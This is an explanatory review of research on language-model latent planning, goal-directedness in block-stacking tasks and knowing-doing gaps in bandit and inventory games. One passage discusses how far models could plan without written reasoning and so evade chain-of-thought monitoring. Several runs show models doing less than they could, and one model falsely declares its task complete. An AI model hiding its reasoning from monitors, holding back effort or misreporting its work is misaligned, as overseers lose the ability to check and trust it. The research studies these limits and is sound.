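Xu, Yu and colleagues call the models' horizon "myopic". The parity result supports this less strongly than it seems to. Qwen3-32B could hardly do the task without writing out the count, so the lack of an early answer mostly confirms that it can't count a long sequence silently. The method also examined one position at a time, so it could have missed a plan spread over several positions.

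Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch and avoided probes, because a probe may work out an answer that the network hasn't. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between two sets of codes, A and B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The sum covers every pair of codes. If A and B were two fair coins that always landed the same way, the sum would be 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2), and for independent coins it would be zero. In the experiment, A summarized the network's processing of the prompt, and B summarized its state when it produced a later token.

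On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine each other, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. The shared information stayed high when the models had to find a route through a graph. On short routes, the models carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first while processing the prompt, as they might if they worked backwards from the destination. The horizon therefore seems to depend on what the task requires.

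Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model gave one correct route, its activations still carried information about the other. The activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy when the routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were longer. This is some evidence that the model represented alternative futures. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they can't tell whether the model compared the two routes before choosing.

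### When no plan turns up

If changing a model's representation of "accountant" changes the article it writes before that word, the model can plan that far ahead. Such a change is stronger evidence of planning than a correct answer, because a model can also write a good couplet by finding a rhyme at the last moment. But the ability may be narrow, since the Qwen-3 model that planned for "an" hardly planned for couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen describe such abilities as piecemeal.

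Failing to find a plan is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the tools miss a good deal. Nainani and colleagues looked for plans among features that together reproduced at least 60% of the model's original prediction, so a plan could lie in whatever they left out. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying rhyme features missed a fair number of them. The results would look the same whether the tools missed a plan or the model had none.

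Improvising on a task doesn't show whether a model can plan. Gemma-2-2B improvised its couplet but planned on 13 of the Python exercises. A model that can plan may still improvise when it doesn't need a plan. To learn more from a failure, researchers need a task on which improvising doesn't work.

### A task that requires looking ahead

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, built such a task from star-shaped graphs. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central starting point, and the target lies at the end of one of them. The model receives the connections in random order and must name the first point on the way to the target, without writing any reasoning. A small example with two branches might look like this:

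```
Connections: 3-9, 1-7, 5-12, 4-1, 12-3, 7-5
Start: 5   Target: 4
```

The start connects to 12 and 7, and nothing near it indicates which is correct. Tracing back from 4 leads to 1 and then to 7, so the answer is 7. Each branch has three points beyond the start, which the researchers count as three planning steps. A longer branch requires more repetitions of the same method.

A guess is right more often when there are fewer branches. For k branches, the researchers therefore converted accuracy into a skill score:

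skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and showed it only the correct first point, so a model got no credit for tracing the route halfway back. If training succeeded, they returned to the original model and trained it on graphs one step deeper. They counted training as successful if the model beat chance on graphs with at least one of five branch counts, by a margin that guessing would produce less than once in 100,000 tests.

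| Model | How it learned the task | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

GPT-5.4 appears only with prompts because OpenAI does not offer public fine-tuning for it. The researchers switched off its hidden reasoning.

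Among the models trained for the study, a very large increase in size added only two steps of planning. Size helped much more with the number of branches. The larger models could handle graphs with ten branches of three points each, but the smallest couldn't. GPT-4o solved those graphs, which have 31 points, but failed on graphs with two branches of six points each, which have 13, so the total number of points is not the obstacle.

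During training, a model usually learned first to name any point next to the start, which is no better than guessing. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When runs of the small transformer failed, the network ended up memorizing its training graphs. Making that network deeper or wider didn't raise its limit.

The exact limits are less certain than the general pattern. At five steps, GPT-4o was nearly perfect with two, three, five or ten branches but no better than chance with four. Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four or five branches. Four branches are unlikely to be harder than both three and five, so some results probably depend on luck in training, and a model might learn a strategy for six steps if training were repeated. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples for each kind of graph because of the cost.

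GPT-5.4's limit of five steps without examples is also borderline. At six steps, its skill averaged 0.19 and was above zero for every number of branches, but none of the five 100-question tests met the strict threshold by itself.

With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4's average skill at six steps rose to 0.63. The examples were graphs and answers, so unlike the prompt that helped GPT-5-Thinking with the 8-puzzle, they gave the model no method to copy. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 could already plan six steps ahead and that instructions alone had not been enough to make it do so. At eight steps, it did no better than chance even with examples.

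### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis then tested the fine-tuned models on deeper graphs without further training. Models that had learned from five-step graphs still beat chance at up to eight steps (one passage in the paper implies nine for GPT-4o). The same models had learned nothing when trained directly on six-step graphs, so they could apply the strategy to graphs that were too deep for them to discover it from.

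On graphs deeper than those in training, the models often named a later point on the correct branch instead of the first one, apparently because they had stopped tracing back too early. Such errors made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's mistakes. In long Tower of Hanoi solutions, models also seemed to know the method but could not carry it through, although on the graphs the failure happens within the computation of a single answer.

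The researchers then taught the strategy explicitly, so the models did not have to discover it. Open language models trained to write out the route from the target back to the start learned to do so in about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at 20 steps. With the small transformer, the researchers also gradually removed the written steps, so that the network had to do more of the work internally. It then managed six steps with two branches. With three or more branches it still failed beyond three steps, so discovering the strategy was not its only problem.

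Easier examples can also help a network learn the strategy. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), in which small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep graphs became almost perfect at 15 or more steps without writing anything. The architecture therefore allows much deeper latent planning than training on a single depth produced.

These results make brief fine-tuning harder to use as a test for hidden abilities. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a hundred five-step examples greatly improved its performance, and the improvement carried over to deeper graphs, which would normally suggest a latent ability. Yet a hundred six-step examples produced no improvement, a result normally taken to suggest that the ability is missing. When training rewards only complete success, fine-tuning may fail only because the model never found the strategy, so training on an easier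 version first is a fairer test.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis are mainly interested in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or harmful intent. Monitoring is more dependable if a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at a complicated task than if it only tends to. The depth ceiling is evidence that models have to write it out, at least when they must discover a strategy from final answers alone.

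Most large models do not learn under that restriction. Their training data probably includes easy and hard versions of many problems, which makes it more like Saparov and colleagues' mixed graphs than like training at a single depth. A developer could also teach a model a strategy in writing and then train it to use the strategy without writing it out. But GPT-5.4 presumably trained on such varied data and still got no further than seven steps. Models of early 2026 therefore seem to need to write out longer plans on this task, though a change in training could reduce that need.

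## A block-stacking test of how fully models use their abilities

With instructions alone, GPT-5.4 planned fewer steps ahead than it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of shortfall in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They had models build towers from simulated blocks, predicted how good the towers would be if each model used its abilities fully, and compared the prediction with what the model built. Most models fell short of the prediction, often because they used rough measurements that they could easily have improved. It is less clear that a lack of inclination caused the shortfall.

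### A score relative to the model's own ability

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their score compares three averages:

GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result on a task. "Random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "predicted" is the average result the model would get if it fully used its abilities.

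Suppose, with invented figures, that the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15.0 cm, the model's abilities should give 17.5 cm, and its towers average 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15.0) / (17.5 − 15.0) = 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72, so it achieves 72% of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow. A second model also averages 16.8 cm, but it measures less accurately, and its abilities should give only 16.8 cm. It scores 1 because its towers are already as tall as its abilities predict.

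A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model could do. The score is undefined when ability makes no difference to the result, because the predicted and random results are then equal and the denominator is zero.

### From measuring errors to a predicted tower

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure any block's height, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height. The prompt includes a warning about this noise and a note that repeated measurements help, and it sets no limit on the number of measurements.

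If one block is 8 cm tall and another is 9 cm, comparing a single reading of each gives the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging five readings of each block cuts this to about 3%.

To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block, and they recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that measures this well while building the tallest two-block tower:

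1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs on the full task.
2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower they make.
4. Choose two blocks at random and note the height of that tower too.

Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.6 cm and the simulation adds random errors of +0.1, −0.4 and +0.3 cm. The blocks then appear to be 9.1, 7.6 and 7.9 cm tall, so the simulated model picks the first and third and gets 16.6 cm instead of 17.0 cm. The predicted height is the average over 10,000 such rounds. Because this prediction includes measurement errors, a model is not penalized for being unable to measure perfectly.

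This quantifies the conditional analysis of ability by using a model's performance on the separate task as a proxy for what it does when it tries.

### Four tasks and eight models

The test has four tasks, each of which breaks down into abilities that the researchers could measure separately.

| Task | What the model must do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
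| Cognitive Effort | Read the heights in the prompt and name the split into two towers that makes the lower tower as tall as possible | Listing possible splits, calculating tower heights, picking the best split from a list |
| Plan and Execute | Find that split and build it | The same three, plus building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, find the split and build it | All five |

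Three blocks can be split into two towers in three ways, four blocks in seven and five in 15, so a model can check every split. To make building harder, the software replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt to 20% of its replies to the model. In one run, the model called an excerpt about large language models a great explanation and declared its task complete, although it had stacked the wrong blocks.

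Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google; GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI; and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask with 30 random seeds, using three, four and five blocks. The researchers excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of the excluded runs came from the smaller models, so those models' scores may be somewhat too high.

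### Fewer readings in larger jobs

Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when the whole task was to measure one height. The type of larger job made little difference. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several readings of each. It then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built worse towers than it could have.

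Taking fewer readings can also make sense. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of only the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and still built the tallest possible tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most models did not. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise measures effort and performance separately, because effort may not show in the result.

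Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the researchers could not be certain the gap was real. In the forum post *GDM paper*, a reader estimates that both models score over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%, and concludes that the test is mostly saturated. Such a test could hardly show whether a newer model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence that models leave abilities unused therefore comes mainly from the weaker models.

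The scores are also sensitive to small errors, because the tallest pair is only slightly taller than a random pair on average. If block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, a random pair averages 15 cm. The tallest pair averages 16.25 cm with three blocks and 17.5 cm with five. With three blocks, a model whose towers average 16 cm would score 1 if its predicted height were 16 cm, but 0.8 if the prediction were 16.25 cm.

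The results for building the towers differed from those for measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built about as accurately during Plan and Execute as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building on its own but did no better than the other models on the larger task, which lowered their scores. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some models may be less "impatient" when a subtask comes last. A simpler explanation is that a tower has a clear point of completion, but the model must choose how many measurements to take.

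### A stable ranking, and a prompt that helped a little

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. Some of this agreement arises because the tasks share subtasks, and the Combined task contains all of them. For example, a model that measures too little will lose points on both tasks that involve measuring.

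Two other tests check the earlier ranking more independently. In the first, the model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a preset height and the model could either stop or start again. Willingness to rebuild matched the ranking except among the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight models. In the second, the researchers counted how many readings a model took when estimating a single height. The median matched the ranking except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the mean matched it much less well because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action.

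The models' responses to the tower's collapse can also be interpreted in more than one way. The software reported that strong winds had caused the collapse. In one run, an earlier version of GPT-4 stopped at five blocks because the wind seemed to make a taller tower infeasible. Gemini 1.5 Pro rebuilt its tower after a collapse at 11 blocks and got all 15 in place. The GPT-4 model may have been less persistent, or it may have drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion about the wind.

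Everitt and colleagues also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked by adding "Really go for it" to its instructions or telling it that its answer didn't matter. On Information Gathering, the first message improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. They report that even with the encouraging message, it still performed far below what they predicted from its measuring ability. This is hard to reconcile with their other finding that the model was so close to full goal-directedness on this task that they couldn't be sure it fell short.

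If the models tend to stop measuring too soon, a prompt should be able to correct this. But "Really go for it" doesn't specify what a model should do more of. A fairer test would be to tell the model to take at least ten readings of every block. This would not teach it anything new, because it already takes repeated readings when measuring is its only task. If its towers then matched the prediction, the earlier shortfall would almost certainly have been due to disposition.

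### Long contexts and the skill of combining

A model might measure worse during a larger job because the prompt and conversation are longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. They asked for the height of the first block, then the second, and so on, and finally asked for the towers. The conversation was at least as long as in the ordinary task, but the results were generally better. Length is therefore not the main explanation for these models. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a partial exception, since it did worse in long conversations on the Combined task with four or more blocks. The researchers did not run this check on the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

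The check leaves another explanation open, because the researchers also organized the job for the model. Working out which subtasks a job needs, and keeping the final aim in mind during each one, may be a separate ability. A model that lacks it could fail the whole job even while fully using its other abilities, which may be what happened in the route-finding and segment-tree experiments.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports the same weakness on multi-step questions, such as finding who wrote a book and then when that person was born. Depending on the task, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose separate steps it could solve. The gap was no smaller in the version with 405 billion parameters than in the one with 70 billion, and it did not always disappear in the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

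*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar failure with chess positions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to turn a compact one-line notation into a board drawn in text characters, to reason about such a board, and to turn the board back into the notation. But when the model had to do all three in sequence, it almost never produced an exactly correct answer.

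Everitt and colleagues accept that their inference fails if a model can't see how the subtasks fit together. They reply that, in the records of the runs, models nearly always approached the job in the right way, measuring first and then considering how to stack the blocks. But in the three two-tower tasks, the prompt had to hint that the first split a model thought of might not be the best.

One published run shows why a sensible approach is not enough. In the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated that its three blocks were 6, 8 and 6 cm tall. The best split stacks the two 6 cm blocks together, which makes the lower tower 8 cm tall. The model instead decided to put the 8 cm block on a 6 cm block, which leaves a lower tower of 6 cm. This choice was wrong even on the model's own estimates, so more readings would not have helped.

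The evidence that models are disinclined rather than unable is therefore strongest in Information Gathering. The only extra work in that task is measuring several blocks instead of one and comparing the results, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark in the Combined task shows that a model can identify that more readings would help and still not take them. In tasks that require finding a split, a low score could reflect either unused ability or trouble combining skills.

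### When the small task doesn't show full ability

The prediction also assumes that a model does its best when it has only one height to estimate. But Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in that task as a sign of how goal-directed a model is, which implies that some models try harder at it than others. In one run, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings of a block and stopped. It could have taken 30, which would have reduced its typical error by more than two thirds.

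If a model holds back on the small task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score for goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues reply that they only need small tasks to require less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that their results support this, because otherwise the models would have appeared fully goal-directed or the length of the conversation would have explained the drop. The reply supports the finding that models fall short, since correcting the error would make the shortfall larger. It gives less support to the ranking of models, because a model that holds back equally on both tasks could score higher than one that measures very carefully on the small task and only fairly carefully on the large one.

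A score can also be too high because a model does unusually well on the larger task. The researchers acknowledge that such a task might be more motivating, or might give a model time to notice and correct a mistake in one part while working on another. They adjusted the prompts to reduce this effect.

A model can score 1 on one task and still leave abilities unused on another. Several models used their abilities fully on Cognitive Effort but not on other tasks. Dividing the same task differently might also reveal a shortfall that the first division missed. The method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts whose results predict performance on the whole task, which excludes most real work. Everitt and colleagues hope that scores on suitable tasks will indicate how a model behaves on others, but every task they used involves stacking blocks. They suggest that establishing goal-directedness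 as a reliable measure would take hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

### Brevity as a competing goal

Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which may conflict with an instruction to build the best possible tower. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) reports a similar conflict in tests of how well agents understand their environment. Developers typically optimize agents to complete tasks in few interactions, so the agents explore too little to learn much about their environment.

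A tendency to keep the whole conversation short would explain the drop in readings quite well. Five readings of one block take five turns, while five readings of each of five blocks take 25, before the model has started to build. A model with this tendency would therefore take fewer readings per block in the larger job, even if it gave accuracy the same priority.

Everitt and colleagues accept that training for brevity could conflict directly with stacking blocks precisely. They compare this to how people and animals weigh any explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. They think the score is still useful because it measures how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt, whatever else it may be pursuing. That is a fair answer for a user who wants to know how much effort to expect. But a developer trying to fix the problem behind a low score would need to know whether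 the model has a weak tendency to pursue goals or a strong tendency to be brief, and the score can't distinguish between them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a deeper version of this difficulty. They accept that comparing an agent with its own abilities could in theory separate unwillingness from inability. But they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because it is unclear how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player who wants to win a match can look the same from outside as one who wants to win it in under a certain number of minutes. Similarly, a model in the block test could aim for the tallest possible tower or for a tall tower built in a reasonable number of steps. The prompt asked for the tallest tower and said that readings were unlimited, so the researchers had good reason to score models against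 that goal, but the models may have acted on something closer to the second.

### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

All eight models are now old. They could all reason in writing before each action, but none wrote a long chain of thought during the test, as reasoning models do. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but left them out because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made the results hard to score. They therefore have no evidence on whether reasoning models would use more of their abilities. No published study appears to have applied their score to the models of 2026, but three studies from that year are relevant to the same question.

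Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, on navigating grids with walls. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and more crowded. They compared its moves with the best possible ones instead of with its own measured abilities, so a bad move could reflect inability or lack of effort.

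In one variation, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached its destination 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Since it could clearly find the way, the detours are better evidence of a tendency to get distracted than of a missing ability.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, covered 15 much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used each model's results on benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and following instructions to predict how well it would handle simulated customer requests at a bank. The predictions came from a statistical model fitted to the results of other developers' models. They call the difference between the observed and predicted scores the capability realization gap.

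The Claude models tended to do better than their benchmark results predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse. On the two reasoning benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 70.6 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 74.0. On the bank tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.7 for choosing the right action and 40.7 for recovering from mistakes, while Claude Opus 5 scored 59.6 and 69.4. The gaps were fairly consistent across subsets of tasks.

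The gap shows only that a model does better or worse than others with similar benchmark results. If every model used half its ability, every gap could be zero. A negative gap may also mean that a model lacks a skill the benchmarks don't test, such as using software tools. The gaps Guo and colleagues report are therefore weaker evidence about unused ability than a comparison of a model's performance on a task with its performance on the parts of that task.

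In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, the closest current parallel to the block test, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several of them into one prompt. They measured accuracy on single questions again in separate runs, so that lucky answers during selection would not create a false drop in accuracy. The questions were unrelated, and the model only had to answer them in order.

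Claude Opus 5's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten at once. Accuracy fell more for open models, and most for those trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so context length does not explain the drops. Accuracy stayed about the same only on two sets of questions that need little reasoning.

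The models wrote less reasoning about each question as the number of questions grew. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a question in a prompt with k questions, the decline approximately followed this formula:

T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

The median value of m was −0.54, which means that a question in a group of ten would get about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. Every question lost roughly the same share, so the errors were concentrated on questions that had needed long reasoning. When the researchers cut the reasoning short themselves, the errors fell on the same kinds of question, which supports the view that shorter reasoning caused them.

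This is much like taking fewer readings of each block, but it occurs in a current reasoning model and on tasks that hardly require combining skills. It makes unused effort a more plausible explanation for the block test too. Li and colleagues cut Claude Opus 5's output by 24%, with a drop in accuracy of only 0.4 points, by grouping questions according to how much worse the model did on them when they were asked together and putting the most affected questions in smaller groups.

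Even here, ability and disposition are not completely separate. Li and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to generalize, because the way a model budgets its reasoning works tolerably well for single questions but transfers poorly to groups of them. The model can answer each question, and no rule stops it from reasoning for longer. But it may be unable to judge which questions in a group need more reasoning, and telling it to try harder would not give it that ability.

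## Models that state the right action and take another

In the block test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several readings of each block, then moved on after one. Researchers call it a knowing-doing gap when a model states or computes the right action and then takes another. Stating the right action is not clear evidence of an unused ability, because a model can write a correct answer that has no influence on what it does next. It can also describe a problem correctly and still make a bad decision about it.

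### A room full of buttons

The best-known measurement comes from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which used multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The prompt describes a room with coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward that varies around that button's fixed average, and the agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. The button that has given the best rewards so far may not have the highest average.

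The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) deals with this by adding a bonus to each option's average payoff. *When Greedy Wins* includes it in this form (*When Greedy Wins* (2025) is another study of language models on bandits):

score = average payoff + C · √(ln(total pulls) / pulls of this option)

The weight C sets how much the bonus counts, and the bonus is larger for options the agent has tried less often. Suppose that after 20 pulls, option A has averaged 0.6 over 16 pulls and option B has averaged 0.5 over 4. With C = 1, A's bonus is about 0.43 and B's is about 0.87, so A scores 1.03 and B scores 1.37. The rule picks B, whereas a greedy agent would pick A for its higher average. An untried option has an infinite score, so the rule starts by trying every option once. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) reports that the total reward lost under UCB grows only with the logarithm of the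 number of pulls, and that no method can achieve slower growth in the long run.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, compute each button's score and act on the result. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each. Its calculations were correct 87% of the time, counting any that gave the right button the highest score, even if the numbers were slightly off. When its calculation was correct, the model still made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the choice the rule recommended only 21% of the time. The paper's figures are inconsistent (its introduction puts the greedy share at 64%), but greedy choices clearly outnumbered those the rule recommended.

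The researchers counted a press as greedy only if it went to the highest-scoring button among those already tried while some other button scored highest overall. No press can fit that description once the model has tried every button, so choosing A over B in the example above would not count as a greedy error. The experiment mostly found that the model tended not to press new buttons.

Gemma may also have made some of these errors because it misunderstood what a missing score meant. In worked examples that the researchers wrote for a separate training run, an untried button's score is entered as "NaN" (not a number). If Gemma also left untried buttons without a score, choosing the largest number on its list would look greedy even though it followed its own numbers.

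*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This model identified the best option at only 13.7% of steps and chose that option in 41.6% of those cases. Random choice would have picked the same option 33% of the time, so the model's calculations seem to have had little influence on its choices. A model trained to read scientific papers did slightly better, at 16.5% and 50.3%.

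### Getting a model to try new options

When free to choose which buttons to press, Gemma 2 27B tried about 65% of them if there were ten and 45% if there were twenty. It tried hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. When the options were ten numbered arms instead of coloured buttons, it tried almost 90% of them. The underlying problem was the same, so the model could explore more than it did with colours.

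Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models learned from their own chains of thought, with the payoffs as the reward. Both lost less reward after training, and the share of buttons the smaller one tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for each new button it tried during training helped more, raising that share from about 50% to 70%.

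The researchers say that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the two smaller ones. The trained models explored more and earned more, but this doesn't show that their choices followed their calculations more closely.

The largest improvement came from making the models try every button once at the start. With that change, the 27-billion-parameter model played almost as well as UCB, so it could evidently use information about the payoffs once it had it. But the change removed the only situation where greedy errors, as the researchers define them, can occur, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had become better at following its own conclusions.

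Greedy play can work well in a short game. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB, which spends its first 20 presses trying each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short. Gemma's choices in the test of the gap were still mistakes, because the instructions told it to follow the rule.

### Ordering stock with hidden problems

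In the bandit test, a formula determines the right choice. In most practical decisions, some relevant facts are hidden, so a bad result can mean that a model misjudged the situation or that it judged correctly and still acted badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a game designed to distinguish these two failures.

The model manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Each week it reads a report on sales, freight prices, port waiting times and so on, then places an order and writes down its reasons. Its costs depend on six things it can't observe directly: demand, the supplier's health, the freight market, port congestion, the quality of the goods and the state of the Suez Canal. Shipping a unit by sea normally costs $4 and takes three weeks, while flying it in costs $15 and takes one week. Each missed sale costs $20. A model that spots trouble early can therefore deal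 with it cheaply.

Judging the total cost requires a reference player, and some earlier tests used one that could see the hidden facts. Suppose the port becomes congested in week 10, but the weekly reports don't show it until week 12. A reference player that sees the congestion reacts in week 10 and finishes $2,000 ahead of the model. Some of that difference comes from information the model could not have had, and some may come from information it had but failed to act on. The total isn't enough to tell how much comes from each.

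Deb and Krishnan's reference player gets the same weekly reports as the model, so it too would have to wait until week 12. It keeps a probability for each possible state of the six hidden factors and updates them with every report. It then samples about 200 possible futures and picks the action from a short list that costs least across them.

This makes the comparison fairer, but a model could still lose by drawing worse conclusions from the same reports. The reference player also knows the game's true probabilities, such as how likely congestion is to persist, while the model gets only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan therefore checked the models' beliefs separately by having another language model list the problems named in each week's written reasons.

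They scored each game like this:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player)

The simple rule tops up the stock to about 93 units every week, counting units in transit, and ignores the warning signs. A model scores 0 if it does no better than this rule and 1 if it matches the reference player. In one game, costs were $9,101 for the rule, $6,932 for the reference player and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the rule, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference player saved $2,169, so the model scored 562 / 2,169, or 0.26.

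Each model played the same 50 games once.

| Model | Problems noticed | Average delay in noticing | Average skill | Games cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 |

The models noticed problems about equally well, and the two with the lowest scores noticed them slightly sooner. DeepSeek usually did better than its average score, since its median was 0.15 and it beat the simple rule in more than half the games. Even so, differences in noticing problems can't explain differences in skill this large.

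Deb and Krishnan conclude that the failures are in acting rather than perceiving, but naming a problem is weak evidence of understanding it. A model that writes that the port is congested gets full credit whether it expects the congestion to last one week or eight, and the right order depends heavily on that expectation.

Deb and Krishnan's direct measure of the knowing-doing gap is also hard to interpret. It is how often a model ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem, and it ranged from 24% to 34%. In weeks when there was a problem but the model failed to name it, the model ran out less often, between 11% and 19% of the time. This is presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand, as Deb and Krishnan acknowledge. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, and a model can avoid shortages by spending far too much,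 as the two lowest-scoring models seem to have done.

### Too little and too much

In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 recognized in week 16 that the port was becoming congested and skipped that week's order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, with 104 units in transit and the port still blocked. It wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline" and ordered nothing. The reference player kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the port cleared.

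DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although 117 were already on their way and customers bought only about 20 a week. It was still paying for these decisions after the canal reopened, and it scored −1.45 for the game.

Neither model acted against its own stated decision. Claude concluded that it should order nothing, and it ordered nothing. Its mistake came between the diagnosis and the decision, when it treated units stuck behind the congestion as available. Gemma's gap was different because it had already worked out which button to press. STOCKTAKE tests whether a correct diagnosis leads to a good decision, which requires a lot of planning.

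Some apparent failures to act may not have been mistakes. In 63% of the games in which defective goods got through, GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection, though it named the problem in its reasons. An inspection costs $40 and catches about 70% of the defects. At the highest defect rate, 6%, a batch of 20 contains an average of 1.2 defective units, each costing at most $35 for rework and a missed sale. Inspecting that batch would save an average of at most $29, which is less than the inspection costs, so inspections are worthwhile only for larger batches.

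GPT-5.4 also failed to lock in its freight price in 87% of the games with a price spike. Doing so is free, so this looks more like a missed opportunity. But it helps only if done before the spike, because it fixes the freight price at that week's level.

### Plans that agents write and then drop

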